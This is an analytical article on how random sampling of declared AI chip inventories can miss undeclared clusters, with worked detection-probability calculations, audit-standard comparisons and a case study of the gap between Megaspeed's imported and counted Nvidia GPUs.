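# Undeclared AI chips and the limits of random inspection

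## What a random sample of declared chips can show

Proposals for monitoring advanced AI often rely on counting chips. In the simplest version, an inspector gets a list of AI chips from a company or government, picks some entries at random, and visits the listed addresses to check that the chips are there. If they all are, the inspector learns something about the chips on the list but nothing about any that the owner left off.

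The chips discussed here are accelerators, which are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). A cluster is a set of accelerators that one party controls and that can work on a task together. The declared inventory is the inspected party's list of its accelerators, with their locations and owners. It serves as the sampling frame, the list from which a random sample is drawn. The coverage gap consists of the accelerators that should be on the list but are not. A completeness check is any test of whether the list leaves something out.

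Suppose an owner declares an inventory of 10,000 accelerators and keeps another 2,000 in an undeclared building. The inspector draws 300 serial numbers at random from the inventory and finds all 300 chips. If 1% of the listed chips had been missing, the sample would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, so the inspector can reasonably conclude that few listed chips are missing. This conclusion holds because every listed chip had the same 3% chance of selection and the owner could not know beforehand which ones would be drawn. The 2,000 undeclared chips had no chance of selection, and would have had none even if the inspector had checked all 10,000 listed chips.

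Financial auditors already face this problem. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), defines a population as the full set of data that an auditor both samples from and wants to draw conclusions about. With chips, those two sets can differ, because the inspector samples from the inventory but wants a conclusion about everything the party owns. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US listed companies, every item in the population should have a chance of selection, and the auditor projects the findings onto the items that the sample came from. The standard also warns that an auditor who samples recorded items cannot detect omitted ones, a limit that applies almost unchanged to chips.

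PCAOB separates sampling risk from nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than a check of every item would, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong, including the use of a procedure that does not fit the question, and it can remain even when the auditor checks every item. For example, writing to customers to confirm the debts on a company's books will not reliably reveal debts missing from the books. The risk of missing the 2,000 accelerators in the undeclared building is a nonsampling risk. PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make this kind of risk negligible. That may be fair for a company with invoices and bank statements to compare, but it seems much too hopeful for an inspector who faces a government with a reason to hide chips.

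### Checking the list in both directions

Auditors who count goods in a warehouse trace items from the records to the goods and from the goods to the records. The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 501* (2023), an Australian standard whose inventory paragraphs follow the international standard ISA 501, describes both kinds of test count and treats them together as evidence that the records are accurate and complete. According to study notes for accountancy students published by aCOWtancy, the first kind tests whether the recorded goods exist, and the second tests whether the records are complete.

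An inspector going from list to floor takes an accelerator's serial number from the inventory and looks for that chip in its rack. This catches chips that the owner has sold, moved or never had. An inspector going from floor to list chooses a rack, reads the serial numbers in it and looks them up in the inventory. One serial number without an entry proves that the list is incomplete.

A floor-to-list test, which checks whether the chips found on site appear in the inventory, covers only the floors that the inspector can walk on. If every serial number in a declared hall turns up in the inventory, the inventory is probably complete for that hall. Chips in an undeclared building across town still have no chance of being selected. AUASB has auditors consider all the locations where a company holds stock, and seek confirmation from, or carry out checks on, third parties who hold stock for it.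 Auditors can do this only for the locations and third parties they learn about.

So the inspector also needs records from outside the declared inventory. The PCAOB's examples are shipping documents, which can reveal sales that a company never recorded, and later cash payments, which can reveal unrecorded purchases. For AI chips, the inspector could pick a shipment from a manufacturer's records or a customs entry and look for those chips in the declared inventory. These records also have gaps, and they help only to the extent that the inspected party did not influence them.

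A chip missing from the declaration may have an innocent explanation. It may have arrived after the date of the count, or belong to someone other than the operator of the building (AUASB has auditors watch for both with ordinary goods). Split ownership is common in colocation, where one firm provides the building and power and its customers bring the computing equipment, and each side might leave the declaration to the other. PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether a misstatement comes from error, misunderstanding, carelessness or fraud, and an inspector would need to ask the same before accusing anyone. Even an innocent omission leaves a coverage gap, so the inspector should be less confident that the list is complete.

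### How a chip can be missing from the list

Some chips are missing because of how their owner came by them.

- The owner bought them and never declared them. Purchases through shell companies make this harder to trace, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list them as a way to evade financial monitoring. The seller still has a record of the sale, though perhaps under another buyer's name.
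- The owner acquired them before declarations began. Wasil and colleagues count the use of older chips among the ways round customs monitoring. If nobody kept shipment records at the time, a new declaration system starts with a stock of unknown size that only the owners can describe.
- A producer whose output nobody records made them. Local manufacture is the other evasion that Wasil and colleagues name against customs monitoring, since a chip that never crosses a border leaves no customs entry. They propose inspecting chip factories to establish how much each one produces.

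Others are missing because of where they are.

- The owner keeps them at an undeclared site. Wasil and colleagues mention underground data centres, and cooling systems that pump heat into a large body of water, as ways to defeat satellites.
- The owner keeps them in an undeclared part of a declared site, such as a second hall or some extra rows of racks. Inspectors already know the address. Whether they find the chips depends on which doors they may open.

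A hidden chip has both an origin and a location, and the two can combine in different ways. Chips bought through a shell company can end up in a secret building or behind a locked door in a facility that inspectors visit every year. Searching the building and searching the sales records are separate chances to find them.

Checking a random sample of listed chips gives some protection against hidden clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of inspecting AI chips to verify that nobody has sent them to undeclared data centres. If the listed chips are in place, nobody built a hidden cluster by emptying the declared ones. How useful this is depends on the length of the list. A missing one per cent of 10,000 chips is 100 chips, which matters little, but one per cent of a million is 10,000, enough for a serious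 cluster. Even a perfect result rules out only this one source of supply, and all five of the routes above remain open.

Chips can also be missing from a list because the rules don't require them to be declared. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that, according to the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's planned disclosure rule for data centres would cover only GPUs that fall under US export controls. The remaining GPUs would not be a coverage gap in the sense used here, because no one would be required to list them, but the declared total would still not measure all the AI computing in Malaysia.

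### Undeclared uses and undeclared clusters

Baker and colleagues set out a framework that shows where a stock check fits among a verifier's other tasks. In it, organisations declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for, and the verifier checks that these declarations are correct and complete, meaning that they leave out no clusters or uses.

The verifier has to establish that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The paper's subgoal 2.A is to rule out undeclared uses on clusters the verifier knows about, and subgoal 2.B is to rule them out on clusters it does not know about. Subgoal 2.B covers both undeclared clusters inside known data centres (2.B.1) and standalone undeclared clusters (2.B.2). Here a cluster is computing equipment, and a data centre is the facility that houses one or more clusters.

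If a party secretly trains a model on a declared cluster, every chip is in its rack and every serial number is on the list, so the verifier needs evidence of what the chips are doing rather than a count. Counting can help find a cluster hidden inside a known data centre, where the verifier has an address, a building to walk through and an electricity connection to measure. A standalone cluster has no known address, so the verifier must either search for the site or work forward from records of chips made and sold. The coverage gap concerns only these two kinds of undeclared cluster, and a party that wants to cheat will probably choose whichever route is least likely to be discovered.

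The number of undeclared chips also matters, because Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, by which they mean the power of thousands of high-end AI chips controlled by a single entity, possibly across many locations. Forty forgotten accelerators at a university would make an inventory incomplete but would fall far short of a violation on that scale. Baker and colleagues also note that a party could exceed the threshold in total while keeping both its declared and undeclared clusters below it. If the threshold were 4,000 chips, a party could divert 2,500 chips' worth of time on its declared cluster to a secret project and run another 2,500 chips in an undeclared cluster, for a total of 5,000. They suggest a buffer, for example setting the threshold for each check at half the overall figure. With a threshold of 2,000 for each check, both parts would count as violations.

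Wasil and colleagues draw a similar line, between unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. Their distinction is about permission, while Baker and colleagues' is about disclosure. An owner might openly declare a data centre that is larger than an agreement allows, in which case it would be disclosed but not permitted. Of the ten verification methods Wasil and colleagues review, five need little or no access from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. These five matter for checking whether a declaration is complete, because site inspectors, however thorough, go only where the host has agreed to let them.

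### Who inspects now

No AI treaty inspectorate exists. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* treats verification as something still to be developed, and finds no consensus on whether mechanisms built into the hardware could work between states. The expert estimates it reports range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Baker and colleagues say the existing methods are at an early stage.

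The closest existing practice is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China and some other countries, and its officials look for diversion, the movement of chips from their approved buyer or place to another. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, agents from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security carried out an on-site end-use check at the computing company Megaspeed in June 2025, together with Singapore law enforcement. Commerce had asked Nvidia for its sales records a month earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Getting the records first makes sense because they came from a party other than the one under inspection. Inspectors can still learn little from such a check about chips that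 a buyer obtained from someone who does not appear in those records.

Chip sellers do part of the checking themselves, and a US rule that took effect in November 2026 gives them more of this work. The law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each, well below the thousands that Baker and colleagues have in mind. The rule counts capacity across linked sites, so splitting a cluster between buildings does not avoid the requirement. If the data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the rule treats the supplier as knowing of a prohibited use.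 US-headquartered recipients in five countries, including Malaysia, are exempt from the licence requirement for shipments there but must file monthly reports.

Some governments, including Malaysia's, are far from having a list of chips to sample. On 1 December 2026 Johari told Parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", and he asked Washington for the names, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Three weeks earlier, bdnews24 reported in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he had described a planned law under which companies wanting to build data centres would disclose the operators, the locations and the number of GPUs they bring in. With a declared number for each site, an inspector could pick sites at random and count the GPUs. To pick individual chips, the inspector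 would need serial numbers, which Baker and colleagues regard as helpful for verification but not strictly necessary.

The American list would help Malaysia find importers it does not know about. But if officials build their register from it, they cannot later use the same list to test the register. A match would show only that they had copied the names correctly, because a buyer missing from the American list would be missing from the register too.

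## A clean inspection recalculated with a hidden cluster

Suppose an owner declares 100,000 accelerators and uses 1,000 of them, or 1%, for a training run that an agreement forbids. An inspector draws 299 chips at random and examines each one. Every draw has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that the owner uses properly, so the chance that all 299 do is 0.99^299, or about 5%. The detection probability, which is the chance that a check finds a violation if there is one, is therefore

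1 − (1 − 0.01)^299 ≈ 0.95

The numbers are illustrative, but 95% is a realistic target. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) settles for 90–95% for the most sensitive nuclear material, because further measurements soon add little.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied this kind of sampling to rules on AI training. In this scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training. The inspector confirms a sampled chip's serial number, reads the record of its snapshots and looks for signs of tampering, and the owner must match every snapshot to the records of a declared training run. A single chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run exposes the run. The 95% detection probability above assumes that every misused chip carries such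 evidence. At the rate Shavit uses, one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, about 5% of chips would have none from the past month, and the detection probability would fall to 94%.

The scheme also needs someone to monitor the supply chain, so that owners cannot train on undeclared chips. Buyers already had hundreds of thousands of accelerators by 2023, and Shavit concedes that governments may be unable to locate many of them. A training run small enough to fit on chips that governments cannot locate could escape the scheme.

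### Adding the undeclared chips to the calculation

Let h be the chance that a violation, if there is one, runs on undeclared chips. Let d be the chance that other checks, such as a search of shipment records, find it there. Then

overall detection = (1 − h) × 0.95 + h × d

With a complete list, h is zero and overall detection stays at 95%. If h is 0.3 and nobody looks beyond the list, d is zero and overall detection falls to 0.7 × 0.95, or 66.5%, even though the sample is just as large and random.

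To get from there to what the inspector should believe after a clean result, we need a starting point. Say that before the inspection there was a 10% chance of a violation, and that the checks never raise a false alarm. Bayes' rule then gives

chance of a violation after a clean result = 0.1 × (1 − D) / (0.1 × (1 − D) + 0.9)

where D is overall detection. It may be easier to picture 1,000 owners, of whom 900 comply and 100 don't. All 900 get a clean result. With h at 0.3, 70 of the violators use declared chips and 30 use hidden ones. The sample misses 5% of the 70, which is 3.5 on average, and all of the 30. That makes 33.5 violators among 933.5 clean results, or 3.6%. If the lists had been complete, all 100 violators would have used declared chips, the sample would have missed five of them, and the figure would have been 5 in 905, or 0.55%. So the same clean result leaves more than six times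 as much risk when there is a 30% chance that a violator would use hidden chips.

About nine in ten of the violators who slip through (30 of the 33.5) are using hidden chips, so a bigger sample helps little. Raising it from 299 draws to 459 lifts detection on the declared chips from 95% to 99%, but lowers the chance of a violation after a clean inspection only from 3.6% to 3.3%. Inspecting all 100,000 declared chips would lower it to 3.2%. Keeping the original 299 draws and adding a search with an even chance of finding the hidden cluster (d = 0.5) would lower it to 2.0%. Even a search with a 12% chance of success would lower it as much as inspecting every remaining declared chip.

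This compares the value of the checks but not the effort they take. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the 160 extra draws would take one person about two months, and a search for hidden clusters could take far more work. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of where enforcement of AI agreements would break down, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) name hidden capacity as the problem most likely to defeat verification. They don't conclude that research should concentrate on it, since progress may be harder there than in monitoring known chips. But to get below 3.2% in this example, an inspectorate has to search for chips that aren't on the list, however much work that takes.

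The result depends heavily on h, and 0.3 is only an assumption. The table shows the remaining chance of a violation after 299 clean draws for other values of h.

| h (chance that a violation runs on undeclared chips) | Nobody looks beyond the list (d = 0) | Other checks find half of hidden clusters (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.0% |
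| 1 | 10% | 5.3% |

In the bottom row, where any violator would use hidden chips, a clean sample leaves the inspector at the original 10%.

Assuming no false alarms is reasonable for the sample, where a forbidden training run either shows up on a chip or doesn't. It is much less reasonable for completeness checks, because a late delivery or a split between owner and operator can make an honest owner's list look incomplete. Suppose the search for hidden clusters also flags 10% of the owners who comply. Among the 1,000 owners, it would flag 90 innocent ones and find 15 hidden clusters. The chance of a violation after a clean result would rise only from 2.0% to 2.2%, but most of the gaps the search found would have nothing to do with concealment.

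*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) is a precedent for treating inspections this way. It models an inspection in which one fictitious state checks whether another state's declared nuclear weapon is real, following a design by the arms control verification group at AWE, the British nuclear weapons establishment. The model covers cheating by the host, such as tampering with the inspection equipment, and is meant to allow for errors in the inspectors' own tests. In the chip example, allowing for such errors would mean using the 94% from Shavit's snapshots in the formula instead of 95%.

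### When the violator can choose

So far h has been a fixed number, as if violators picked a route by lottery. An owner who knows how the inspectors work can pick the safer one. If the sample would catch a violation 95% of the time and the search for hidden clusters would catch it 50% of the time, the owner builds a hidden cluster, and overall detection is 50%. If nobody searches, it is zero. The formula turns into

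overall detection = the lower of 0.95 and d

and the remaining risk is the one in the bottom row of the table. A larger sample does nothing at all here, because no violator would use the declared chips.

Baker and colleagues state this as a general rule about their verification subgoals. A verification system's chance of detecting a violation is approximately the lowest chance among its subgoals, since a violator has to get around only one. They add that this assumes the violator has no practical reason to take a bigger risk, such as the high cost of one of the routes. That exception could matter quite a lot, because a hidden cluster needs a building, a power supply and staff who keep quiet, while an owner with 100,000 declared chips already has all of these. Some violators would probably use their declared chips and risk being sampled, so h would be high but below 1.

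Checks can also deter cheating. Shavit describes the violator as a "covert adversary", one who may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. If owners behave this way, a good enough search for hidden clusters will prevent some violations as well as find others, and the 10% starting figure should be lower. The calculation above leaves this out, so it may understate the value of completeness checks.

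Another exception to the weakest-link rule is a violation split between declared and undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer because of this tactic. They say that splitting may raise or lower the chance of detection, depending on how likely each check is to succeed and how correlated the checks are. Either outcome is easy to produce with the 1,000-chip violation.

- Suppose the search finds half of all hidden clusters, whatever their size. An owner who puts 500 of the chips in a hidden cluster and misuses 500 declared ones faces a 78% chance of detection from the sample and 50% from the search. If the two checks are independent, that comes to 89%, and the owner would have done better to hide all 1,000.
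- Suppose instead that the search finds 80% of hidden clusters above 900 chips and none below. Hiding all 1,000 chips carries an 80% risk. If the owner hides 900 and misuses 100 declared chips, the search finds nothing and the sample has only a 26% chance of hitting one of the 100.

In the second case, splitting the chips works better for the violator than either pure strategy, so the weakest-link rule overstates the chance of detection. If a search gets much worse below a certain cluster size, a violator can keep a hidden cluster just under that size and take the rest of the chips from the declared stock. Several owners could do something similar together. Shavit considers a government that makes many firms each contribute a few chips to a shared run, and suggests that the verifier treat them as one large owner, which would require many more samples.

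### The same result in chips

Percentages are hard to act on if nobody agrees about h. The result can also take the form of a number of chips. After 299 clean draws, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the owner is misusing fewer than 1,000 of the 100,000 declared chips. For everything the owner has, the bound becomes

1,000 + U

where U is the largest undeclared stock that the inspector cannot exclude. With U at 20,000, the owner could have up to 21,000 chips at work on something forbidden, and nearly all of that uncertainty lies outside the list. If the inspector is 95% sure of each part, the sum holds with at least 90% confidence. Any declared chips that the agreement exempts from monitoring have to go into the sum as well. Shavit thinks that some exemptions would be necessary, since there is no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate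 modelling.

Estimates of U vary widely. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If that share applied to the owner in the example, about 1,500 chips would be missing from the list and the bound would be roughly 2,500.

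Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful. They conclude that if a party actively conceals its facilities, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. If the declared chips in the example are H100s, the bound is between 11,000 and 101,000. At the upper end, the owner could have as much undeclared computing power as declared.

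Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced too, so they put a rough upper limit of about a million chips on the largest hidden cluster. The 15.7 million estimate is based on a dataset, but the reduction from 4.5 million to about a million is their judgement. For a single company, an inspector could estimate U by subtracting the chips counted at its sites from the chips it imported, a comparison that matters in the Megaspeed case.

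U should at least stop growing if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory. The undeclared stock would then consist of chips made before the agreement, plus any newer ones that escaped tracking. Shavit expects old chips to matter less as newer ones become more powerful.

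An agreement's rules could also take U into account. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses declaring data centres in stages: those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and then progressively smaller ones. Staging might better match the requirements to what intelligence services can detect, so that states don't commit to more than anyone can check. The proposal acknowledges that this also gives states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres in the meantime.

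### Several checks that miss the same clusters

An inspectorate would run several completeness checks. Suppose it runs three, which on their own would find a hidden cluster 50%, 40% and 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so together they find 79% of hidden clusters. If they mostly miss the same clusters, the two weaker checks add little to the best one, and the total stays at about 50%.

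Something in between is more likely. Suppose half of hidden clusters are easy to find and half are hard. The three checks find 80%, 60% and 50% of the easy ones but only 20%, 20% and 10% of the hard ones. The checks still average 50%, 40% and 30%, but together they find 96% of the easy clusters and 42% of the hard ones, or 69% overall. An inspectorate that assumed the checks were independent would claim 79%. A violator who could ensure its cluster was hard to find would face a 42% chance of detection.

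The most obvious reason several checks might miss the same cluster is its small size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000, its cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or hospital, and at 100 the whole site fits into a 12-metre container. Electricity use also becomes harder to distinguish from that of ordinary customers as sites shrink, so small clusters are harder to find with both satellites and power records. Smaller sites also have fewer employees who could become whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests that power use would probably not reveal AI chips spread over many sites, since plenty of existing data centres have enough capacity to host them.

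That paper recommends tracking the chips themselves, from production through resale. This seems to complement a satellite search better than a second method that depends on the size of the building would, because sales records fail when a sale is missing or under a false name, which has little to do with whether cooling towers are visible from above. Chip tracking and satellite searches are still not fully independent, since an owner careful enough to buy through a shell company will probably take care to hide the building too.

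Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that they call "largely independent": security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Chip security features and whistleblower programmes do seem independent of each other, but whistleblower programmes and interviews seem less so. According to the paper, whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether they can lie undetected, so a small team of loyal, well-prepared people could defeat both.

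With h at 0.3, three independent checks would leave a 1.1% chance of a violation after a clean result, and three that share their blind spots would leave 2.0%. If the violator always chooses the hidden route, the figures are 2.3% and 5.3%. An inspectorate could learn whether its checks are closer to independent or to sharing blind spots by trying them all on the same known sites and seeing whether they miss the same ones.

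### What an inspectorate should report

Only some of these inputs are measured. The inspector knows the length of the list, the number of chips sampled and what was on them. The 95% can be calculated from these if the draws were random and an examination reliably reveals misuse.

The value of d is partly measurable. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed every one below. They warn that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis, and that the effects of deliberate concealment remain very uncertain. Detection rates for chip smuggling are also uncertain, because they depend on an estimate of how many chips went undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, against a median estimate of 660,000 in total. *Verifying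 Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 verification mechanisms, including some against covert projects, by "an informal assessment" of costs and benefits. The ranking may help a government decide what to fund first, but it doesn't provide a value for d.

The remaining inputs, h and the 10% starting figure, are judgements. There is no AI treaty, so there is no record of violations to estimate them from. Even with such a record, past violators would be a poor guide if new ones adapted to the checks.

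An inspectorate's initial estimate of the chance of a violation can easily decide its verdict. Baker and colleagues accept that a verifier will never be completely certain, and mention 90% credence as a level it might consider enough. An inspectorate that starts from a 10% chance of a violation is already at that level before inspecting any chips. One that starts from 50%, perhaps because the two sides distrust each other, ends up 95% confident of compliance after 299 clean draws if the list is complete. With h at 0.3 and no other checks, it reaches only 75%. Three completeness checks that miss the same clusters raise that to 84%, and three independent ones raise it to 91%. So whether a suspicious government reaches 90% could depend on whether the checks miss the same clusters.

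An inspectorate would therefore do better to report its findings separately than to publish one confidence figure. It could report the sample result as applying only to the declared chips, then give the largest undeclared stock it could not rule out and the evidence for that number. If it also gives a probability of compliance, it should give a range and list the values of h, d and the starting figure it used, so that each government can substitute its own.

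Reporting U separately also lets an inspectorate raise a concern without accusing anyone. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the IAEA can report possible non-compliance when it cannot verify that a state is compliant, even without proof that the state has diverted nuclear material. An AI inspectorate with the same power could report that it found nothing wrong with the declared chips but could not rule out another 20,000 elsewhere.

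## Megaspeed: chips imported and chips counted

The calculation above used U for the largest undeclared stock that an inspector cannot rule out. Public records allow a rough estimate of U for one company, Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that US and Singaporean officials inspected in June 2025. According to customs data, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia's staff found about 86,000 when they visited its sites. Megaspeed denies breaking any rules, and nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are.

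Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang) founded Megaspeed in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its founding, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed rents out computing power, and its customers include the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Thairath Online explains that US rules allowed such rentals as long as the chips stayed outside China. Investigators therefore wanted to know whether the chips had stayed in Southeast Asia, and also whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese company. The research group C4ADS (2026) describes a network of owners who may have ties to China.

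### What each total covers

In a December 2025 investigation quoted by Epoch AI, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs between its founding and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of the investigation, attributes the import total to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by a firm called Big Trade Data.

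A customs entry gives the recipient, a description of the goods, a product code and a price. The goods are usually whole servers or racks, so somebody has to work out how many chips they contain. One of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks contains 72 GPUs. A typical server holds eight. Converge Digest, for example, reports a purchase of 1,632 B300 GPUs in 204 servers. Confusing a rack with a server therefore makes the count wrong by a factor of nine. The type of chip can be harder to establish than the number. Tom's Hardware describes a Dell server model that can take several different Nvidia chips, or chips from AMD or Intel.

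The prices offer a rough check on the conversion. Dividing $4.6 billion by 136,000 gives about $33,800 per GPU. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* describes another deal, in which an Indonesian telecoms company paid around $100 million for 32 racks of 72 GPUs each, or about $43,400 per GPU. At that price, $4.6 billion would have bought about 106,000 GPUs, which is still 20,000 more than Nvidia counted. This estimate is probably too low, since many of Megaspeed's chips were older and presumably cheaper.

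The total also depends on which records the investigators have. A few months before Bloomberg's report, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used a different trade-data service, ImportGenius, and found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products. The two figures cover different periods and different parts of the company, so they don't contradict each other. But a reconciliation, which compares two independent totals and explains the difference, would have found no shortfall if it had used the smaller figure. At $33,800 each, $2 billion buys about 59,000 GPUs, fewer than Nvidia counted.

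Nvidia's total is also a conversion. In the passage that Epoch AI quotes, Nvidia catalogued "Megaspeed-owned servers and racks" equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. As worded, this excludes equipment that Megaspeed imported but someone else now owns, and equipment at sites that Nvidia's staff did not visit. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that Nvidia made spot checks across Megaspeed's sites several times during 2025. The 86,000 may well be a sum of counts from different days, in which case a server that moved between visits could have been counted twice or missed.

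### Where 50,000 chips could be

The difference between the two totals is

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

or 37% of the imports. In hardware, that is 6,250 eight-chip servers or nearly 700 racks.

The gap looks worse for Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced generation at the time. They made up more than half of the imported GPUs, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them in the data centres. The table uses 5,000 for "a few thousand" and is based on the assumption that this figure and the 86,000 come from the same visits.

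| Type | Imported | Counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | at least 68,000 | about 5,000 | at least 63,000 missing |
| Older chips | at most 68,000 | about 81,000 | at least 13,000 too many |
| All | 136,000 | 86,000 | 50,000 missing |

Nvidia seems to have found more older chips than Megaspeed imported. Perhaps the customs data missed some shipments, or somebody recorded older chips as Blackwells. If the data missed shipments, Megaspeed imported at least 149,000 GPUs and the real gap is at least 63,000, because the surplus of older chips hides part of the Blackwell shortfall. An inspector should reconcile each model separately so that a surplus of one doesn't cancel a shortage of another.

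Several explanations would produce a gap like this, and a different record would test each of them.

| Explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| The chips arrived after Nvidia's visits | Delivery receipts and the dates of the visits |
| They were in storage | Serial numbers from the boxes |
| They were at a site that nobody visited | Data centre leases and electricity bills |
| Megaspeed had sold them lawfully | Sales contracts and the new owners' inventories |
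| The import total is too high | Packing lists with a serial number for each server |
| Somebody sent them to China | Export entries, or serial numbers found in China |

Late arrivals can explain only part of the gap. A batch of Blackwells arrived in November 2025 and may have been too late to be counted, but most had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg published.

Storage is a better explanation. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start (the Trump administration scrapped it). A company rushing to beat a deadline could easily end up with more chips than it had room to switch on. A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton cites a report that US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Nvidia inspected warehouses as well as data centres, and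 one of its officials said the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored chips made up the difference. The number of chips in storage might have settled the question. Without it, the storage explanation requires a rental company to have left about $1.7 billion of chips idle for half a year or more, which is possible but would have been expensive.

Megaspeed may also have had sites Nvidia's staff never saw. The data centres Nvidia described to Washington did not match those Megaspeed described in public or in private. A new count would also be difficult because the sites change. By February 2026, Bain Capital's data centre unit had given all 68.4 megawatts it had set aside for Megaspeed to another customer, according to Free Malaysia Today. If Megaspeed's chips were ever at those sites, an inspector would now have to find out where they went.

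The import total could be too high because it adds Malaysian and Indonesian imports together. A server that entered Malaysia and then went on to Indonesia would be counted twice unless someone removed the duplicate. Conversion errors could also inflate the total. A GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors, which are not GPUs, so counting both would give 108 per rack instead of 72. Even if this error affected all 136,000, the true number would be about 90,700, so the error alone cannot explain the gap.

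Diversion would leave the same gap as any of these. Epoch AI's model of chip smuggling allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips having gone to China. That range seems right if the two totals are the only evidence. To narrow it, an inspector needs to know how the company responded when someone tried to check.

### Nvidia's account of its own count

In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs its partners shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". Jensen Huang told Bloomberg the same month that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. By mid-December Nvidia had softened its wording, saying it had identified "substantially" all of the products. The 86,000 GPUs it catalogued are 63% of the imports in Bloomberg's total, so Nvidia's December claim can be true only if the warehouses held most of the rest or Bloomberg's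 total is much too high.

Huang had to defend these statements under oath before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing him of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Her account of his claim goes further than either of Nvidia's statements. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Asked whether his earlier statements about Megaspeed were true, he said, "I made statements that were truthful."

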